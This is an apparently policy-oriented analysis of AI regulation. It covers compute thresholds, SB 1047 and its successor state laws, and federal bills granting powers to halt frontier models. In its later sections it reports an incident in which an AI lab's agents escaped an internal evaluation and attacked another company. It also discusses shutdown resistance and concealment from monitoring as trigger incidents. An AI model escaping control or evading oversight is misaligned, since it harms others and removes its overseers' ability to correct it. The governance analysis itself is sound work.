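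Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive requires developers to buy liability insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission did not propose it. The AI Act does require the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems to carry liability insurance, unless the state assumes their liability. The revised directive no longer lets countries cap total liability, but this doesn't help victims if the developer can't pay what it owes.

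### How well compute identifies risky models

Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory text, calls for thresholds that are strong predictors of a model's generality and capabilities. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best available metric for an initial filter because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. They reject using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Pistillo and colleagues largely agree, adding that performance generally improves with compute, although particular abilities can appear suddenly. They also note that OpenAI and Microsoft suggested compute thresholds in 2023, before any law contained one.

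The AI Act largely follows this advice. When a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, its developer must evaluate it and can then choose safeguards based on the results. The developer must also secure the model and report incidents, regardless of what the evaluation finds.

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the most developed case against compute thresholds. Hooker, who then led a research laboratory at the model developer Cohere, reviews machine-learning research and finds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones because of better data, better training methods or more computation when they are used. She concludes that thresholds in their current form will probably fail to reduce risk. Her evidence shows that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular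 model is. It is less damaging to the use of compute as a filter for choosing which models to test, because a filter's value depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold. Neither Hooker nor the defenders of thresholds provide that count.

Computation at the time of use is a growing problem for the threshold, which counts only training compute. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 operations to produce one token, so a 500-token answer takes about 5 × 10^14. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about a hundred times higher, and the answer to a hard question may be much better. A developer with a model just below 10^25 FLOP could therefore make it considerably more capable after release without crossing the threshold.

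Distillation also lets a cheap model acquire expensive abilities. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of answers, and a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them:

- generating the answers: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP
- training the smaller model: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Even if the company has to count both steps, the total is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold. The smaller model won't match its teacher in everything, but it may in one dangerous field if the answers concentrate there.

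### Efficiency gains and proposals to update the threshold

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer needs only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to do what once took 10^25, a 27-fold reduction. Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to results from language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated a fourfold gain per year.

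| Estimate | Compute needed three years later for what took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months (slow end of the interval) | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Halving every 8 months (central estimate) | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Fourfold a year (Amodei) | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Halving every 5 months (fast end of the interval) | 7 × 10^22 |

More recent experiments suggest that a single rate is misleading. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without important innovations and found far smaller gains than the historical trend implied (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the improvement they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage grows with the scale of training. If they are right, small developers have benefited less from better algorithms than the table suggests, and a fixed threshold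 stays useful for longer. The study did not cover distillation, which gives small models another way to catch up.

The compute used for frontier training runs doubles roughly every six months, according to a figure Ansari cites. At that rate, a model at the end of 2026 would need about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to be as close to the frontier as a 10^25 FLOP model was in mid-2024. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. The threshold therefore covers a growing number of models well behind the frontier. It also misses models trained with less compute that have abilities that once required a frontier run.

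Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Hooker prefers a threshold that changes as the field advances, such as a percentile of recent models' compute, combined with other indicators of risk. Article 51 already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no formula or timetable. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

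Raising the threshold would focus the AI Office's small staff on the most advanced models. The example model, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer be classified automatically. The change would do nothing about small models with a specific dangerous ability, which the Commission would have to designate. But the Act requires a designated model to have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises as those models improve. A model that can help design a pathogen in 2029 may be just as dangerous as a frontier model with the same ability was in 2026, yet its developer could argue that it is too far behind the frontier to qualify.

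## US state laws from SB 1047 to independent audits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have used compute in more ways than the EU's AI Act does. It combined a compute threshold with mandatory testing, a ban on releasing dangerous models, customer checks at large computing clusters, outside audits and civil liability. Both houses passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws that keep the threshold and many of the reporting requirements. Only Illinois requires outside audits, and none of the three laws imposes duties on cloud providers or bans the release of dangerous models.

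### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At the $5.60 per chip-hour used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $520 million, so any model over the compute threshold also met the cost test. If the price had fallen below about $1.07, the cost test would have exempted some models above 10^26 operations. This limited how many smaller companies the law could cover as computing became cheaper. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year.

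The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other comparably grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

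A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that set out the tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.
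3. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.
4. After release, it had to send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

The second and third duties also applied to a company's internal use of a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, such as writing its own software. No official had to approve a release. The bill did not define "unreasonable" risk. The developer first judged which risks were unreasonable, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a release that broke the law. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol and testing, and how the protocol compared with those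 of similar developers.

The hardware duties applied to anyone operating a cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to establish the customer's identity and means of payment and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator had to keep its records for seven years, show them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

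These checks would have missed some of the training runs they were meant for. Reaching a peak of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at their 8-bit speed. But 32,500 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a provider with only that many could have rented them out for the whole run without checking anyone. Operators would also have faced only a small penalty, up to $50,000 for a first violation. Renting out 101,000 H100s at $5.60 per chip-hour brings in that much in about five minutes.

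### Liability without insurance

The bill set much larger penalties for developers, based on compute. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, although the bill did not specify how the money would reach the victims.

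Two further provisions made it harder for a developer to avoid paying. A developer could not use a contract to shift its liability to its customers. A court could also make a developer's affiliates pay if the corporate group had structured itself to limit liability unreasonably and this would have prevented recovery. The second provision addressed one cause of the judgment-proof problem, placing a risky business in a subsidiary with few assets, but it did not address developers that simply had too little money.

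Compulsory insurance would have helped with that, but the final text doesn't require it, and there is no sign of such a requirement in the earlier drafts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyses the March version, summarises the bill as safeguards for developers and computing providers, a new state oversight body and a public computing cluster. This is only weak evidence that the March version had no insurance clause, because such a short summary could have left one out.

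### The veto and the replies to it

SB 1047 divided the AI industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, partly because they feared it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Companies that publish their model weights, such as Meta, had a particular reason to worry, because they would have had to take reasonable care over copies that other people modified. This duty would have lasted until someone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a copy, which would have made that person a developer in their own right. The shutdown duty would have applied only to models that the company directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted.

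Supporters of SB 1047 argued that voluntary promises were not enough. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said nobody can enforce them, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, wanted a law "with real teeth". Both statements appear in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's test for which models it covered. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might become equally or more dangerous. He also thought the bill ignored how a system was used, because it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions whether or not the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He accepted that California might have to act alone,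 but wanted any rules to be based on empirical study of how AI systems were developing.

Newsom's point about small models is sound, for the reasons Hooker gives in her critique of compute thresholds. But it is a weaker reason to reject the bill, because the gap in coverage could be fixed by adding small models, and the veto left large ones unregulated too. A year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold and therefore the same gap. His objection about use is harder to assess. A model that mostly drafts emails can also help with a cyberattack if asked, so its ordinary use is a poor guide to the worst it could do. But a rule based on capability does burden many harmless products.

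Wiener replied that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not offered this advice while the bill could still be amended. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes the safety protocol and the laws that came later, but it understates the bar on release, which would have applied even to a developer that had followed its own policy.

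### What California, New York and Illinois kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of AI researchers. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how he rebuilt his new bill, SB 53, around the group's principle of "trust, but verify". Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that it had lost provisions on safety and liability.

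SB 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The New York and Illinois laws define catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They send the state a separate summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

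New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Much like SB 1047, the first version would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced that version with text close to California's law. It also introduced the revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act doesn't require outside audits or protect whistleblowers.

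Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits before passing the bill.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
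|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Vetoed | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing duty from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Model threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Company threshold for the main duties | None | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
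| Testing | For critical harm, before release or internal use | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides |
| Condition for release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Published report | Published report and a filed disclosure statement | Published report and a filed disclosure statement |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
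| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duties on computing clusters | Customer checks, shutdown capability | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue | Attorney general, and employees for an injunction | Attorney general, and whistleblowers | Attorney general | Attorney general |

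Under the three enacted laws, a developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says a common state model is emerging, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. This shared model gives California's officials some influence beyond the state, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how they carry out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener thought it was too early to judge whether the law had made models safer, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A federal law could override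 all three state laws before there is much evidence of their effect on safety.

### One developer under the four texts

Suppose a company called Calder had revenue of $600 million last year and is training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The computing power costs about $1.05 billion under the earlier cost assumptions. Calder is over every threshold in the table.

Under SB 1047, Calder would have had to find out whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the three enacted laws, it must run the assessments described in its own framework. The laws list the subjects a framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but Calder chooses the tests and the acceptable level of risk.

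SB 1047 would have required Calder to report to California's attorney general. Under SB 53, Calder sends its incident reports and quarterly summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In New York, Calder reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. In all three states, Calder must publish its framework and a summary of its test results.

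Suppose tests show that Calder's model can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid, and that Calder's safeguards often fail to stop it. SB 1047 would probably have barred Calder from releasing the model. California now allows the release if Calder publishes the required report. New York and Illinois also forbid Calder to develop, deploy or operate the model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The specific penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, plus the unpaid fees.

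Calder's own framework may still prevent the release. If the framework commits Calder to not releasing a model with such abilities, a release would break all three laws once the Illinois framework duty begins. But Calder can change the framework first. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Calder has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public might learn of the change only after the model's release.

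Suppose Calder releases the model, and an attack on the grid causes $2 billion of damage. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought damages as well as a penalty of about $105 million for a first violation or $315 million for a later one. A full $2 billion award would be more than three times Calder's annual revenue, and because the bill did not require insurance, much of it might have gone unpaid.

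Under the enacted laws, Calder pays no penalty if it published its documents, followed its framework and reported the attack on time. If it broke its framework, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in each state, or about 0.17% of its revenue. Newsom wrote in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". This penalty is clear but not severe for a company that has just spent a billion dollars on training.

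The victims would have to sue Calder under ordinary law, such as negligence. The New York and Illinois laws create no new rights to sue, but they preserve existing ones. New York's law also expressly allows the developer to argue that somebody else was responsible. The published framework and test summaries could help the victims show that Calder knew of the danger.

With revenue of $400 million, Calder would not be a "large" developer, so it would not need a framework or an audit and would not have to publish its test results. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers. SB 1047 would have treated it like any other company with such a model. The revenue test reduces paperwork for small companies, but it also exempts from the stricter duties the companies least able to pay for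 a disaster.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

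The auditor checks whether Calder complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. If Calder's framework calls for weak tests and Calder ran them properly, the auditor can truthfully report that it complied. The Illinois audit therefore checks the developer's honesty and internal controls more than it evaluates the model, but it is still the only outside check that any of the three laws requires. The SB 1047 audit would have been broader, covering all the developer's safety duties, including reasonable care and the bar on release. Wiener has predicted that audits could return in California under the next governor, and the state has separately considered two bills on outside assessors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

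### What was lost and gained

SB 1047 would have given hardware all three roles described at the start. Compute would have determined which models the bill covered, cloud providers' records would have shown who was renting the chips, and the shutdown capability would have provided a way to cut a developer off. The enacted laws keep only the coverage test. If a company claims to have used 9 × 10^25 operations but really used twice as much, these laws don't require any cloud provider to check.

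Losing the cluster duties is a moderate practical loss. They applied to customers, so they would not have covered a company that trained on its own chips, and the size threshold excluded many rented clusters. The bill also did not specify who could order a provider to use its shutdown capability. With better drafting, the duties could have provided useful evidence against developers that rent their chips, but no state has since tried to write similar ones.

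The greater loss was SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was vague, and the developer would have judged its own model first, but it would have given the state a legal basis for asking a court to stop a dangerous release. When the Commerce Department wanted Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, it used an export-control letter with no published standard. Under a law like SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had to show a judge that the model posed such a risk, and Anthropic could have answered with its test results.

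The new laws also require developers to report fewer near misses. SB 1047 would have required them to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The new laws count such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, with no known injuries. Under these laws, the company would probably have to report the escape only if the agents had deceived it to get around its controls.

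In return, supporters of regulation got laws that governors would sign. Developers above the threshold must now by law follow the safety policies they publish, which they could abandon at will in 2024. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are also new, and they address a danger that a ban on public release would miss. The Illinois audit reports may be the most useful addition for insurers and courts, because they will provide the first regular outside evidence of whether a developer follows its framework.

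## Bills in Congress that would let government halt a model

Four bills in Congress and a draft by Anthropic would limit the release or use of frontier models through a law written for AI. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. Without such a law, the Commerce Department had to use export law to stop Claude Fable 5. California, New York and Illinois largely let developers decide whether to release a model.

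### Two earlier bills on testing before release

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the first of the four bills, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed a test of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer would have had to run the test before release and submit the results. The office would have had up to 90 days to review them and could have prohibited the release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough.

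The office would have compared each model with a baseline of what a person could do without access to a frontier model. The bill prohibited a release only after the office had ruled against the model, so unless the department's regulations imposed a waiting period, a developer could have published the weights while officials were still reading the results.

Romney's bill also applied to hardware. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to record each foreign customer's name, owners and intended place of use. Owners of data centres with a peak of 10^20 operations per second would have had to report each centre's location. Releasing a prohibited model could have led to ten years in prison, and other violations could have led to fines of up to $1 million a day. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it expired with that Congress two weeks later.

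Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal followed in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have placed a testing programme in the Energy Department and barred developers from releasing models that met this threshold unless they took part. Violators would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill did not set a score that a model had to reach.

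### The three texts of 2026

House members introduced two bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), while Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, led the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft is private and known only through press and law-firm accounts. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) bases its description of the draft's coverage test on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June.

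| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million of computing | "Very large" |
| Company | Any developer of such a model, with more duties for bigger spenders | At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year | Over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year spent on AI research |
| Evaluator | Verifier licensed by Commerce, for the largest developers | None | Evaluator registered with Commerce |
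| Who pays the evaluator | The developer, by implication | Not applicable | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Finding that permits a halt | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | One of four kinds of incident has already occurred | Imminent risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control |
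| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Penalty for defying the order | $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | Not public |
| State law | Displaces state rules on frontier-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No general preemption | Overrides some state rules on the same subjects |

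### What FRONTIER's verifiers would judge

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety framework, as Illinois will require from 2028. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the framework itself is adequate. The verifier's work would extend to models the company uses only internally.

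A verifier would need to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This standard could be permissive. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If the verifier compared only expected values, the model would pass as long as its expected benefits exceeded $10 billion. The people who benefit might not be the ones who bear the risk.

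The bill requires the developer to "retain" the verifier, which suggests that the developer chooses and pays it. The bill forbids fees that depend on the result for the yearly auditor, but leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to Commerce's regulations. A verifier's main reason to be strict is that Commerce must revoke its licence if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, unless the verifier had recommended adequate fixes and the developer ignored them.

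Lawsuits would put little pressure on licensed verifiers, because the bill protects them from claims over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that was merely careless would owe them nothing. Victims could still sue the developer, because the bill preserves generally applicable state laws such as negligence law. Neither House bill requires the developer to carry insurance.

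### From a model's FLOP to a company's budget

The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $100 million instead of a number of FLOP. At the earlier assumptions of $5.60 per chip-hour and 30% of an H100's peak speed, that pays for about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would cover models with about a fifth of the compute that the FRONTIER Act requires. If the price per chip-hour halved, the threshold would automatically rise to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This keeps the law from covering more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but it also means that a model as capable as one covered today could later be exempt.

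The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions in the Kill Switch bill every year and could tighten or loosen them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could only raise the thresholds. Officials would have to consider advances in algorithms, but if those advances made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the department could not lower the threshold to include it.

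The bills also apply tests to the company. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates:

- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also have a safety framework, a yearly audit and a federal registration.
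- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a verifier.

An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan set its threshold at $500 million in revenue for the previous year, Roll Call reported in June. Adding a spending test and lowering the revenue figure brings in companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little. Calder, the invented company from the comparison of state laws, had revenue of $600 million last year and is spending about $1.05 billion on one training run, so under the bill's tiers it would need a framework and an audit but probably not a verifier.

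Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defends these tests as a way to regulate "the handful of companies" at the frontier and spare start-ups, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A better reason to regulate companies is that many of the dangers depend on how a developer guards its weights, supervises its agents and uses unfinished models, and these practices span all its models. A company also can't avoid a spending test by dividing its compute among several smaller models or distilling a large model into a small one. Accountants already measure spending and revenue, but developers have no agreed way to count FLOP.

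The main objection to these tests is that a company's size indicates little about the danger of a particular model. A small laboratory could build a specialised biological model for a few million dollars and fall outside all of them. Revenue is an especially poor guide, because a company can have a powerful model before it has many customers. The FRONTIER Act would put a developer that had spent $20 billion and earned $40 million in its lowest tier, with no framework and no audit. The Kill Switch Act would take even longer to cover a new company, because its test uses the previous year's revenue from the system.

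The move away from FLOP is also incomplete. The FRONTIER Act still requires 10^26 operations, and its emergency orders apply to any developer that meets this threshold, whatever its revenue. Company size determines only how much routine oversight a developer gets. This division is sensible because yearly audits are expensive for a small company, while an emergency order costs nothing until there is an emergency. But the government would know least about the smaller developers it might need to stop.

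### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
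4. To continue the halt, the Secretary must make a written finding with reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, which Lutnick's June order did not do publicly. But the Secretary can make the written finding without a technical assessment if the department has not published relevant methods, which gives the department a reason not to publish any. The Secretary can also appoint the hearing officer. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so a similar one could begin and end before a court considered whether the evidence justified it.

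Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before a halt. This would protect a developer much better against a hostile or mistaken official, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection after June. Requiring approval could also delay a halt when agents are already spreading through other companies' systems. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

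Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would limit other officials' power to halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. An official could still try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason. The June letter relied partly on a rule against diverting technology to foreign military intelligence, so the bill might not have prevented the letter.

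Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could act only after one of four kinds of incident: resistance to a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The first three require no injury, so in that respect the bill permits earlier action than the FRONTIER Act. The response would have to be proportionate and could range from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the developer could treat that as a refusal, and its only remaining recourse would be the federal appeals court in Washington.

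The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems, so that they can carry out such orders. The department would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as reducing the computing power a model gets. The developer would operate these controls, and the bill does not separately require cloud providers to cut off a model. The FRONTIER Act's orders would also bind anyone who knows of an order and takes part in the activity it prohibits. This clause could cover a cloud provider that knowingly kept a suspended model running, although the bill does not mention cloud providers.

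Neither bill could recall weights that people have already downloaded. Rep. Ted Lieu says in a report carried by his office that the Kill Switch Act, as currently written, would not affect open-weight models. Orders under the FRONTIER Act could stop a developer from distributing more copies, and would extend to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. They would bind the developer and those who work with it, but not an unconnected user with a copy.

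A large company might be able to afford the fines. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so a single violation of a FRONTIER order would cost it less than a fifth of a day's revenue. Prison sentences and court injunctions would deter it more. The Kill Switch Act doubles the daily fine but has no criminal penalty.

### A failure during internal testing

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these powers because it began before any release. The Kill Switch Act followed within days, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), but it may not cover such a case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that, to count under the bill, an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", while OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased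 model in an internal evaluation.

The government could answer that the test was over once the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. That reading is reasonable, although the bill does not define "other structured testing". The government would have more trouble with the requirement that the company offer the system to third parties. OpenAI sells access to other models, but the bill requires that the covered system itself be offered to third parties and bring in the $500 million of revenue. If a court treated the unreleased model as a separate system, Homeland Security could not order OpenAI to stop it.

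The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use. It would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report a loss of control, with no exception for tests, compared with 15 days for an incident under the Kill Switch Act. Because the attack had no known injuries, Commerce would have had to show that letting the model continue posed a present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage before it could halt the model. That would have been difficult, because although a model that can break into one company can perhaps break into a hospital network, the Secretary would need evidence that this one could.

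Anthropic's draft probably covers internal failures too, because it lists a model's escape from its developer's control as a source of risk, and the clause that bars other agencies from acting mentions development and internal use. But it would require harm on the same scale, and Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had caused such harm. Romney's bill would have set testing and cybersecurity standards for development, but its power to prohibit a model covered only release outside the developer's custody, not internal testing.

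A simple fix to the Kill Switch Act would be to exempt only incidents that stay inside the test environment. Developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and a law that allowed a shutdown every time a model failed a test would discourage hard tests. This reason for an exemption no longer applies once a model reaches somebody else's computers.

### State law as the main dispute

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" could lead to litigation because California's law is already in force. State attorneys general could still enforce many of the federal duties if they signed up to receive reports. States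 could also continue to regulate how people use AI and to protect children.

The June draft would have displaced state laws on model development for three years. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current minimum into a federal maximum. His objection also applies to the July version, which has no expiry date. The bill would prevent states from responding to a new catastrophic danger with stronger audits, even if Congress did nothing. In exchange, developers would get one set of rules, and the public would get a halt power that none of the three states provides.

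### The White House accord and the new Congress

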